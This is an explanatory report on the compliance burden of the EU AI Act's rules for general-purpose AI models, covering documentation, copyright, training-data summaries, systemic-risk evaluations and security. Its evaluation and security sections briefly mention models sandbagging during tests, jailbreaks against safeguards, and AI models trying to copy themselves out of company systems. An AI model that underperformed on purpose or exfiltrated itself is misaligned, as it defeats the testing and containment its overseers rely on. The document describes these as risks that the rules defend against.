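# The compliance burden of the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models

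## What the rules are and whom they bind

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply on different dates. Most of it covers AI products and how people use them. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large trained networks that companies use to build chatbots, coding assistants and other tools. Since 2 August 2025, that chapter has required developers to document their models, keep a copyright policy and, for the most capable models, assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these developers through its AI Office.

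A company's compliance burden depends on which of these duties apply to it. Much confusion about the Act's cost comes from misunderstanding which companies each duty binds.

### Models and systems

The Act uses "model" to mean the trained network itself and "system" to mean something a person can use, such as a chatbot, a program that ranks job applications, or the software in a surgical robot. One model can be part of many systems, often made by other companies, which the Act calls downstream providers.

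The rules for AI systems depend on how the system is used. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring down to uses with little or no risk. Compliance costs most at the "high-risk" level, which includes software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The provider of a high-risk system must run a quality management system and put the product through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the legal requirements that sometimes involves an outside body. Developers of general-purpose models do not have to do either for the model itself, and their duties apply however the model is eventually used.

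The commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* notes that the Act's first draft did not include general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them after generative AI had spread. Early cost estimates therefore concern high-risk systems, but people still often quote these estimates as if they were about general-purpose models.

In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package that amends the Act. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the legislators referred to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". This is partly a concession to the Act's critics. But the passage is about high-risk systems, for which technical standards and national authorities had arrived late, so it is not evidence about the cost of the rules for general-purpose models.

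A company can have duties of both kinds. If it develops a model and also offers a chatbot built on that model, the company must tell users that they are talking to a machine, and that burden comes from the system rules.

### Which models, and which companies

The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page, covers a model that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

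"Significant generality" cannot be measured, so in July 2025 the Commission offered a rule of thumb based on training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the AI Office counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A processor performing a million billion operations per second would take about three years to reach 10^23.

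The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* page applies "whether for payment or free of charge", so a developer that gives a model away is still covered. The Act binds providers based anywhere in the world if they place a model on the EU market, which means first making it available there, for instance as a download or through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software call the model). Providers must meet most of their duties by that moment, so the rules can affect release dates as well as budgets.

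The rules mostly don't apply to companies that adapt someone else's model. Steptoe explains that, in the Commission's reading, a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 operations. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a business trains a finished model a little further on its own data, uses far less.

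The Act's upper group is models with systemic risk. These have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and their effects can spread widely through the market and society. In practice, the test is again compute. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 51*, a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to qualify. The imaginary processor above would need about 317 years for that, and ten thousand of them sharing the work perfectly would need about twelve days. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

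A fixed compute threshold fits awkwardly with a definition that refers to the "most advanced" models. As training runs grow, models well behind the leaders also cross 10^25, and the heavier duties reach more companies unless the Commission uses its power to raise the threshold. Efficiency gains have the opposite effect, since developers can get strong capabilities from less compute. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) also object that the threshold may catch models that use a lot of compute but that few institutions depend on, and miss smaller ones embedded in critical infrastructure. They report that the figure is already under scrutiny for revision. The Omnibus left it at 10^25.

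There is no reliable public count of the models above the threshold. Hacker and colleagues write that many of the large language models on the market would qualify, while the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page refers to a "small number of providers". Both can be true, since one company may release several such models a year. The list of companies that have signed the Code does not show which providers have models above the threshold, because providers without one can sign it too. Anyone who estimates total cost by multiplying a cost per model by the number of models therefore has to guess the number of models.

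Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the high-impact condition, or once they know that it will. This period can begin before the model exists. According to Steptoe, the AI Office expects developers to plan their compute in advance, estimate the total before a large training run, and notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties continue to apply.

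### Two tiers of duties

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. It requires technical documentation, information for downstream providers, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless the model has systemic risk.

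Article 55 places further obligations on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse. According to the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026), these risks include cyberattacks, the loss of human control over AI, harmful manipulation of people, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards.

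Under the AI Act's model rules, a small European company with a modest language model and a frontier laboratory both have paperwork to do, but the laboratory also has to run a testing programme. An average of their compliance burdens would not be accurate for either.

### The Code of Practice and the guidelines

The articles are short, and most of the detail that costs money to implement is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code's Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55.

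The Code is a voluntary way to meet mandatory duties. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. A provider of a model with systemic risk may rely on a code until a harmonised European standard is published. If it follows neither, it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, according to the text of Article 55 in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

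Signing the Code gives a provider limited legal protection. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that the standard covers. The Code brings no such presumption, and EU legislators said so explicitly in the Omnibus, where they described codes of this kind as having "limited legal effect". They also removed the European Commission's power to give the Code general validity by a formal implementing act. However, the Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods of proof would give them, and it must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

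That promise is relative to other ways of complying, so complying through the Code may still be expensive. An estimate of the Code's cost covers only that route. A company that does not sign the Code must still satisfy Articles 53 and 55, and may spend more or less doing so.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, explain who is covered. They are the source of the 10^23 criterion, the one-third rule and the conditions for open-source releases. They are not legally binding, as the summary in SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains, but they state how the Commission reads the Act and will enforce it. A developer could dispute that reading before the Court of Justice of the European Union, but few would want to plan a product launch on the assumption that they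 would win.

### Dates and fines

Three dates matter for model providers, and the Omnibus changed none of them.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* page gives the original point (b), which applied the chapter on general-purpose models from that date, except for Article 101 on fines. The Omnibus rewrote points (a) and (c) and added point (d), but did not change point (b).

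Enforcement began a year later, on 2 August 2026. The duties were already binding during that year, and providers were notifying models and discussing their compliance with the AI Office, but the Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it can now request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against risks, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

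Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (activeMind.legal, *Article 111*), and the Omnibus did not change this deadline. The extra time probably helps frontier developers little, because they replace their models quickly and each new model has to comply from the start.

The Omnibus did postpone the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment software and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), called this the package's most important change in practical terms. The delay does not cover OpenAI or Mistral as developers of models, so headlines about a "delayed AI Act" are misleading in their case.

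The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider for breaking the substantive rules, giving misleading answers to a request for information, or refusing access to a model. Article 101 has no discount for small and medium-sized firms. Steptoe writes that they would pay the lower of the two amounts, but that rule is in Article 99, which covers other infringements of the Act.

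A company that complies pays no fines, so they are not a compliance cost in the ordinary sense, but the risk of them affects how much a company spends to be on the safe side. The power to withdraw a model has the same effect, and for a firm that depends on one or two models, withdrawal could hurt more than a fine of 3% of turnover.

### Ways of measuring the burden

Suppose a developer already employs twenty people to test its models for dangerous capabilities, and the rules call for work that would occupy twenty-two. The gross cost, which covers all the work the rules call for, is twenty-two full-time equivalents (one full-time equivalent, or FTE, is the work of one person employed full time, usually over a year). If all the existing work counts towards the legal duties, the incremental cost, which covers only the work the developer would not have done otherwise, is two FTEs. Both figures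 are correct, so people can cite the first to argue that the Act is heavy or the second to argue that it is light.

Incremental cost is the better measure of what the law changes, but nobody can observe it directly because it depends on what the company would have done without the law. Past practice is only a rough guide. A laboratory that tested its models thoroughly in 2024 might have cut back under competitive pressure by 2026. In that case, the expense of continuing to test as thoroughly as before is a cost of the Act, even if the laboratory hires no one new. For a newcomer with no safety team, gross and incremental cost are nearly the same.

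The burden also depends on how often the work recurs. A company writes its copyright policy once and then revises it. It must document each model and assess the risks of each model with systemic risk, with some relief on the assessment for models similar to one it has already assessed. Monitoring a released model, reporting incidents and answering downstream providers continue for as long as the model is in use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) shows all three patterns and mentions records that signatories must keep for ten years. An estimate "per company" or "per model" therefore means little unless the reader knows how many models the company releases and whether the figure covers only the first year.

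The cost of a requirement can also be a poor guide to how long it delays a release. Ten people who write documentation while a model is still training cost ten salaries but delay nothing. An outside test that can begin only when the model is finished, and must end before release, may cost little and still hold up the launch by weeks. When competitors release new models every few weeks, a developer may care far more about that delay, which a survey of compliance budgets would not measure.

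## Documentation and copyright duties for every model provider

Complying with Article 53 mostly means documenting how the company built a model, though the company must also follow some rules about collecting training data from the web. This work requires no laboratory or outside tester, and it is unlikely to delay a release unless nobody kept the records.

The Act leaves it to each company to decide who does the work. The second column below is what the tasks suggest.

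| Duty | Who would probably do it | When the work falls | What the developer already has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Training and data engineers, with a compliance officer collecting their answers | Per model, then updates | Architecture, model size, compute logs |
| Information for downstream companies | Product documentation staff | Per model, then on request | API manuals, usage policy |
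| Public summary of training data | Data engineers and lawyers | Per model, then updates | Dataset names, crawl logs, licences |
| Copyright policy | Lawyers, crawler engineers, complaints staff | Once per company, then continuously | Crawler settings, terms of use |
| Authorised representative | Legal department | Once, then a standing contract | Sometimes an EU subsidiary |

### The Model Documentation Form

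The Code of Practice puts the technical documentation and the information for downstream companies on one form. Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* sorts the fields into eight groups: general information, model properties, distribution and licences, permitted uses, the training process, the data, computing resources, and energy. Signatories may use another format if they record the same information.

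The developer should give companies building on the model their part of the documentation without being asked. This part covers, for example, what the model can take in and produce, its intended uses, the software it needs, and how the developer cleaned the data. It leaves out the training compute, the energy use and the reasons for the main design choices, which the developer gives to the AI Office only if it asks. The AI Office must state a legal basis and a purpose, and may request only the items it strictly needs. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. The AI Office can also get some facts in more detail than others can. For example, it can obtain the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) to two significant figures, while everyone else gets a range, such as 100 to 500 billion.

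The form is fairly short. Fifteen of its fields have a recommended length, from 20 words on the architecture to 400 on the training process, for a total of about 3,000 words. Writing the answers takes less effort than getting them from several teams, checking that they are consistent and having a lawyer read them.

A developer already knows most of the technical facts, because it planned the training run around them. Compute needs some extra bookkeeping. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow an estimate of training compute to be off by up to 30%, but they set rules for what counts towards the systemic-risk threshold. A developer that generates 100 private synthetic examples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. It may leave out failed experiments whose results it threw away. A company that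 does not label the jobs on its computing cluster would struggle to work out afterwards which ones count.

Energy use is harder to document. Providers must report the energy used for training in megawatt-hours, but a developer that rents its processors cannot read the electricity meter. It may estimate from the hardware instead. For example, 10,000 processors drawing one kilowatt each for 90 days use about 21,600 megawatt-hours, excluding cooling. If it cannot estimate, it can enter "N/A" and state what information it lacks. For inference, or running the finished model, providers report the computation needed for a task they choose, such as generating 100,000 tokens (word fragments).

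The Commission can prescribe a common method for these figures but does not seem to consider it urgent. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists energy reporting among the subjects that, according to an internal note, the Commission had set aside for the year. Without a common method, the field is easy to fill in for now, but the figures are hard to compare, and developers may have to redo them if the Commission later prescribes one.

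After release, the provider must keep the form up to date and store every old version until ten years after the model went on the market. Storage costs almost nothing, but someone may have to explain a document long after the people who wrote it have left. The Commission's broad definition of a "model" reduces the work, since a model that the same provider trains further still counts as the same model and needs an updated file rather than a new one.

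Downstream companies can also ask for more information if they need it to understand the model or to meet their own duties under the Act. Signatories must answer within 14 days unless there are exceptional circumstances. For a developer with thousands of business customers, this could become the largest recurring task on the list, though good public manuals should reduce the number of requests.

### The public summary of training data

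Authorities must keep what they learn from the form confidential. The training summary is public so that outsiders, especially copyright holders, can see what a model was trained on. The provider must publish it by the day the model goes on the market, on its website and wherever it distributes the model.

The template is six pages long and comes with the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers identify themselves and the model, list their data sources, and describe how they handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. How much they disclose depends on where the data came from:

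- **Public datasets:** the provider names and links each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type (text, images and so on).
- **Licensed data:** the provider says whether it has such licences and for what type of data, but not with whom.
- **Other private datasets:** the provider names the main ones only if their use is publicly known, and otherwise describes them in general terms.
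- **Scraped websites:** the provider names its crawlers (programs that collect web pages), gives the dates and lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content.
- **User data and synthetic data:** the provider says which of its services the user data came from and which AI models generated the synthetic data.

This is a compromise over trade secrets. Developers regard their data mix as one of their main advantages, and they don't have to reveal it. They report the total size of their data only as one of three very broad bands. For text, the top band is "more than 10 trillion tokens".

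Listing the domains takes the most work. A large developer that trained on pages from five million domains would have to list 500,000 of them. A small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) may stop at 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so with the same data it would list 1,000. Either list takes one database query if every document is still labelled with its source. If engineers merged, filtered and de-duplicated the pages years ago without keeping labels, they have to reconstruct the sources, which may no longer be possible for some data. For models from before August 2025, the Commission allows providers to leave gaps that they cannot fill without disproportionate effort, as long as they disclose and justify them. Nor do these providers have to retrain a model to correct past steps that cannot be reversed.

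Developers who rely on Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, have less to do because it counts as a public dataset. They must name and link to it but don't have to list the domains it contains.

It is unclear how much of this work anyone has done. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and describes the crawled domains only by category, such as "legal and government resources". In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Providers probably have the staff to list domains, but a list shows competitors where to look and gives copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit, and a developer may fear both more than a few weeks of engineering time.

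If a provider trains the model further on data that would change the summary's content, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Several models can share one summary if its content would be identical for all of them.

### The copyright policy

EU law allows text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works, unless the copyright holder has opted out. After an opt-out, the developer needs permission (European Parliament, 2026). Every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting opt-outs. One policy can cover all of a company's models.

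The Code's Copyright chapter turns this into specific commitments. Signatories put someone in charge of the policy. Their crawlers may not bypass paywalls or other access controls, must skip websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers, and must obey robots.txt, the file website owners use to mark pages off limits to crawlers. Signatories also take technical steps to keep the model from reproducing protected works, forbid infringing uses in their terms, and give copyright holders a contact point and a way to complain.

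Much of this was already normal practice for companies that run their own crawlers, so the extra engineering may be modest. The legal work is less predictable. Crowell & Moring's *Code of practice for general purpose AI models published* points out that EU copyright law consists largely of directives, which each of the 27 member states writes into its own law, and that signatories remain responsible for checking their policy against the national versions.

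Opt-out technology is also still changing. The Commission consulted until January 2026 on a list of opt-out protocols that developers should honour. It plans to review the list at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. Each revision could require developers to change their crawlers. Pinsent Masons reports that both creators and AI developers have complained about the current tools, and that the Commission has ordered a study of a central opt-out registry. A registry might save developers work by letting them check one source instead of interpreting signals from millions of sites.

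### The authorised representative

A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and deals with the AI Office. This is hardly a burden for a large American company. OpenAI avoids the requirement because its Irish subsidiary is the formal provider of GPT-6 Astra. A small foreign developer with no European office has to find and pay someone willing to take on the role.

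### What open-source developers are spared

Providers of open-source models without systemic risk do not have to prepare the technical documentation, give information to downstream companies or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The Commission reasons that an open release shows people how a model works but reveals little about the data used to train it.

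To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model, and must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The provider may not charge for the model, offer it solely through its own paid or advertising-funded website, or demand personal data in return for access, except for security purposes. It may sell optional support and prohibit dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate.

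The exemption therefore saves less work than it appears to. To qualify, a developer has to publish much of what it would otherwise have written on the form. It must also still meet the two duties that concern data, which are harder than the others to meet from incomplete records.

### Companies that modify a model

Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For example, training an open model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The threshold for modifying that model is therefore about 2.4 × 10^23 operations. If a legal software company fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of contracts, it uses about 4.8 × 10^18 operations, roughly 1/50,000 of the threshold,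 so the provider duties don't apply to it. If another company trains the same model on 6 trillion more tokens to improve the model's Polish and Czech, it uses about 2.9 × 10^23 operations and becomes a provider.

The second company's duties cover only what it changed. It documents the additional training, summarises the additional data and names the original model. But if the original had systemic risk, the company would also take on the heavier duties for the modified model, and those duties could cost far more than the paperwork.

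If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model without systemic risk is instead a third of 10^23 operations. In the example above, a company in that position would become a provider after training on about 700 billion tokens, not 5 trillion. A developer that keeps its compute figures secret can therefore leave its customers worse off.

The Commission expects the test to catch few companies at present, but the one-third threshold is only indicative, so a modifier far below it cannot be completely sure of its position. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), compliance professionals describe an IT company that sold chatbots based on GPT-4, adding only its own instructions and a way to search company documents. It concluded that it was not a model provider but kept technical documentation anyway to be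 safe. Unique AI, a Swiss company that builds AI agents for banks, paid for a legal opinion before reaching a similar conclusion. Endal and colleagues object that a compute test can miss changes that use little compute but make a model much riskier.

### Small firms and researchers

A company with ten employees fills in the same form as one with ten thousand. It has fewer people to share the work and perhaps no lawyer, so the duties are a greater burden for it even if they take fewer hours in total.

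Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *Position* that academics may be covered by the Act without knowing it, because its exemption for scientific research protects a model only while it stays in research use. Machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish their models, and uploading one to a public website may count as placing it on the market, even if it is free. Researchers would then have duties that, according to Wernick and Meding, they lack the time, budget and expertise to meet.

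I think they are right about the legal gap, but their comparison with Meta's or Google's obligations goes too far for this part of the Act.

The heavier duties apply only to models with systemic risk, and a researcher who releases a model under a truly open licence does not have to complete a documentation form. Most academic models are also too small to count as general-purpose AI models. The Commission raised its draft compute threshold to 10^23 operations after noticing that the example models below that level came from academic groups and research non-profits. A well-equipped university can still exceed the threshold, since a hundred of the processors described earlier, running at peak speed, would reach it in about twelve days.

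Some small and public developers have produced the summary without much trouble. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four explicitly labelled summaries in a January 2026 search, but none from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The four came from Hugging Face, which hosts open models, the Swiss public project Apertus, the Polish volunteer project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. Apertus scored best, and the mistakes in the others were mostly small. For example, Hugging Face put information about synthetic data in the wrong field, and SpeakLeash referred readers to outside papers for details of its datasets. These developers may have had an easier job than most, because open projects tend to document their data anyway and Bria trained only on licensed material, about which the template requires little.

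The rules include other relief. Where the *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* (2025) requires proportionate measures, they should reflect the provider's size. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus extended the Act's existing concessions for SMEs to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies. Endal and colleagues call the ordinary duties "manageable", at least for companies that modify models, and say that most of the documentation is needed for other purposes anyway.

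A small company selling its own closed model gains least from these concessions, because it cannot use the open-source exemption and has no earlier provider's paperwork to build on. It has to list fewer domains and gets some leniency on copyright, but otherwise it must produce the same documents as Google.

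## Risk assessment, evaluation and security duties for the most capable models

Article 55 takes a few lines to set out the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* expands these into ten commitments, which take up 40 pages including definitions and appendices. Companies that sign it acknowledge that assessing and reducing systemic risks deserves "significant investment of time and resources". The Commission also draws on the Code when it assesses companies that comply in other ways, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report by the AI policy research organisation GovAI.

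The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting had a few large companies in mind. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that the compute threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. If it does, the chapter would also apply to companies it was not designed for.

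### A work plan for one model

Suppose a large developer has signed the chapter and wants to release a new flagship model on 1 June 2027. Its schedule might look like this, ignoring public holidays.

| Date | Step | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Developer estimates that training will exceed 10^25 operations | Assumption |
| 18 January | Developer notifies the Commission | Deadline: two weeks after it knows |
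| 15 February | Company confirms its Safety and Security Framework | Deadline: four weeks after notification |
| 15 February to 12 March | Public call for outside evaluators | The Code's example of 20 business days |
| 22 February | AI Office has the Framework | Deadline: five business days after confirmation |
| 26 April to 21 May | Full evaluations of the model | The Code's example of 20 business days |
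| 24 to 31 May | Final risk estimates, release decision, Model Report | Assumption |
| 1 June | Release, with the Model Report sent to the AI Office | Deadline: by release |
| 22 June | Full Model Report, if the AI Office has accepted a delay | Deadline: 15 business days later |
| 1 December | Updated Model Report | Deadline: six months |
| 1 June 2028 | Review of the Framework | Deadline: 12 months after release |

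Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly. A developer that plans to use a new model internally for months before launching it therefore cannot assume it has until the launch to comply.

### Notification and the Framework

The notification is a small task. The Framework takes more work, but most of that work comes with the first model because the Framework covers the whole company's approach.

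The Framework sorts each risk into tiers based on what a model can do. For biological weapons, one tier might cover models that help trained scientists, and the next might cover models that help people with no training. The company must describe the safeguards each tier would require and explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It must also name the points in development at which it will run quick tests, divide responsibility for the risks among its staff and directors, and state whether governments or other outsiders influence its release decisions.

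One item requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and to state its assumptions and uncertainties. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or estimates produced with other developers.

The developer must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The Framework is confirmed once it has passed the company's own approval process, which may involve the board. In the example, the first deadline falls in February and causes no difficulty. A developer that notified the Commission three weeks before release would have only one week to confirm the Framework.

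After that, the company must review the Framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the document is no longer adequate. The review must cover how well the company followed its own rules, including each time it did not and why. The company must send any revised version to the AI Office, unredacted, within five business days.

It is hard to say how long a Framework should be. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the final Code contains less detail on these documents than earlier drafts and relies more on general principles. Several developers had published similar frameworks before the Code existed, so they had something to adapt.

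### From four risks to a list of tests

Every signatory must assess four risks: large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. The developer must also look for further risks, starting from five broad types, which include risks to public health and fundamental rights. It considers examples such as major accidents, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and harm to animals. Most of these will probably be excluded, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, affect the EU market significantly and be able to spread at scale. The developer must still describe in the Model Report how it selected the risks.

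For each remaining risk, the provider writes scenarios. One for cyber offence might describe a criminal group with modest skills that uses the model to find and exploit flaws in hospital software. Testers can use this scenario to work out which skills to measure, which tools to give the model and how much help a realistic attacker would need.

The analysis of each risk then has five parts. The developer gathers background information, tests the model, works out how it could cause harm, estimates the probability and severity of that harm, and keeps monitoring after release. Four risks therefore mean 20 pieces of work, although the parts may overlap.

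The background research can draw on literature reviews, expert interviews, incident databases and market analyses. Almost none of it depends on the new model, so a team can do it early and reuse much of it for the next model. The same goes for scenarios, which may need only small changes.

Developers have a lot of flexibility in how precisely they estimate risk. In principle, they may calculate a probability distribution for the damage in euros or just call the risk "moderate", although the method must be state of the art. A numerical estimate that experts would take seriously could take several people months, while a team that already has its test results could agree on a one-word rating in an afternoon.

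### The standard of the evaluations

Testing is probably the most demanding part of the chapter. Signatories may choose among many methods, including question sets, attacks by expert testers, and "uplift studies", which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. They must include some open-ended testing, because a fixed list of questions covers only what its writers thought of.

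A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Developers therefore have to draw out the model's full abilities (elicitation) with better prompts, extra training, more computing time or additional tools. They must at least match what the attackers in the scenario could achieve, and must guard against sandbagging, where a model underperforms because it is being tested.

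Evaluation results must be accurate within the test, provide some evidence of how the model behaves outside it, and be reproducible. In practice, this requires large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and careful records of the setup. Someone also has to read the transcripts, because a software bug or a refusal can make a dangerous model look harmless.

Developers must also test their safeguards, including against attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. A thorough programme will therefore test at least two versions of the model, one with its safeguards and one with as few as possible.

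The people who do this need technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. The chapter gives three indicative qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
- having designed an evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or in wide use
- three years of work in a directly relevant field

The company must give these teams enough computing power for long and repeated runs, engineers to fix problems, and suitable access to the model, which can include access to its internal calculations. Computing power may be the most contentious requirement, because the same processors could be training the next model or serving customers.

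Each team also needs adequate time, and the chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example that is appropriate for most risks and methods, not as a compulsory waiting period. That time includes designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. A team could do some of this on an earlier version of the model, which would leave less work for the weeks before release.

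The 20 days also apply to each set of evaluations separately. One team testing the four risks in turn would need 80 business days, or 16 weeks, while four teams working at once would need four weeks. A large developer can therefore spend money to save time, which a small one often cannot.

It is unclear which tests a developer should run. In a report on safety benchmarks, the Commission's Joint Research Centre described those available for the Code's systemic risks as still in development. The AI Office is still collecting advice, most recently through the Commission's *Call for participants* for an expert workshop on evaluating these models.

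GovAI found that developers' biological evaluations are hard to compare because the methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also found that developers paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give selected users a different level of access from the public. Its nine recommendations include a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological tasks. With that format, developers would not have to invent their own, but some of the other recommendations would add tests that many developers do not run now.

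### Outside evaluators

Besides running its own tests, the company must have qualified outsiders evaluate the model before release, with the same kinds of access, information, time and resources as its internal teams. These evaluators must have expertise in the risk and in model evaluation, have adequate information security, and agree to keep trade secrets confidential.

They must also have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Financial independence is hard to judge because the chapter sets no threshold for the share of income that can come from one developer. A small testing company that earns 5% of its income from one AI developer is probably independent, and one that earns 80% probably is not.

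The AI Office is developing a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, the experts asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office added that its views may change as the field develops, so a developer that signs a contract with an evaluator today takes a small risk that the AI Office will later score the evaluator poorly.

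A developer that cannot find qualified outside evaluators may go ahead without their tests, but only if it started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must also treat the missing tests as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and explain in the Model Report why it had no outside evaluator. This prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release indefinitely.

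In the example, the developer runs the public call in February and March, while the model is still training, and outside evaluators test the model at the same time as the internal teams. The evaluators therefore lengthen the schedule only if they need more time than those teams. A bigger problem could arise if several developers send requests to the same few qualified organisations in the same month.

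### Security

Someone who steals a model's parameters can run it without any of the developer's safeguards. Signatories must therefore protect the parameters throughout the model's life, until they publish or securely delete them.

The chapter requires every developer to plan for an attack by roughly a team of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These attackers already have substantial infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the company. The chapter also requires developers to plan for insiders, which it defines to include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems.

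The required measures start with ordinary good practice, such as multi-factor authentication, regular software updates and filters against phishing emails. Others are more specific to AI companies:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy of the parameters
- strong encryption of the parameters in storage and in transit
- background checks on staff and contractors who could reach the parameters
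- a review of who has access at least every six months
- isolated environments from which a model cannot copy itself out
- a team that watches for suspicious activity and responds to it

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in the Model Report. It may also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable.

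Most of this security is company-wide infrastructure, so the next model needs little extra work. A frontier developer would want much of it even without the Act, because model parameters are among its most valuable property. Measures such as confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data even while a processor is using it, are more likely to be an expense added by the Act.

Models are exempt from the security commitment if they are less capable than some model whose parameters anyone can download. Stealing an exempt model would give a thief little that is not already available. The exemption does not help developers of the leading closed models, but it could free a developer further behind the frontier from the whole commitment.

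### The release decision and the Model Report

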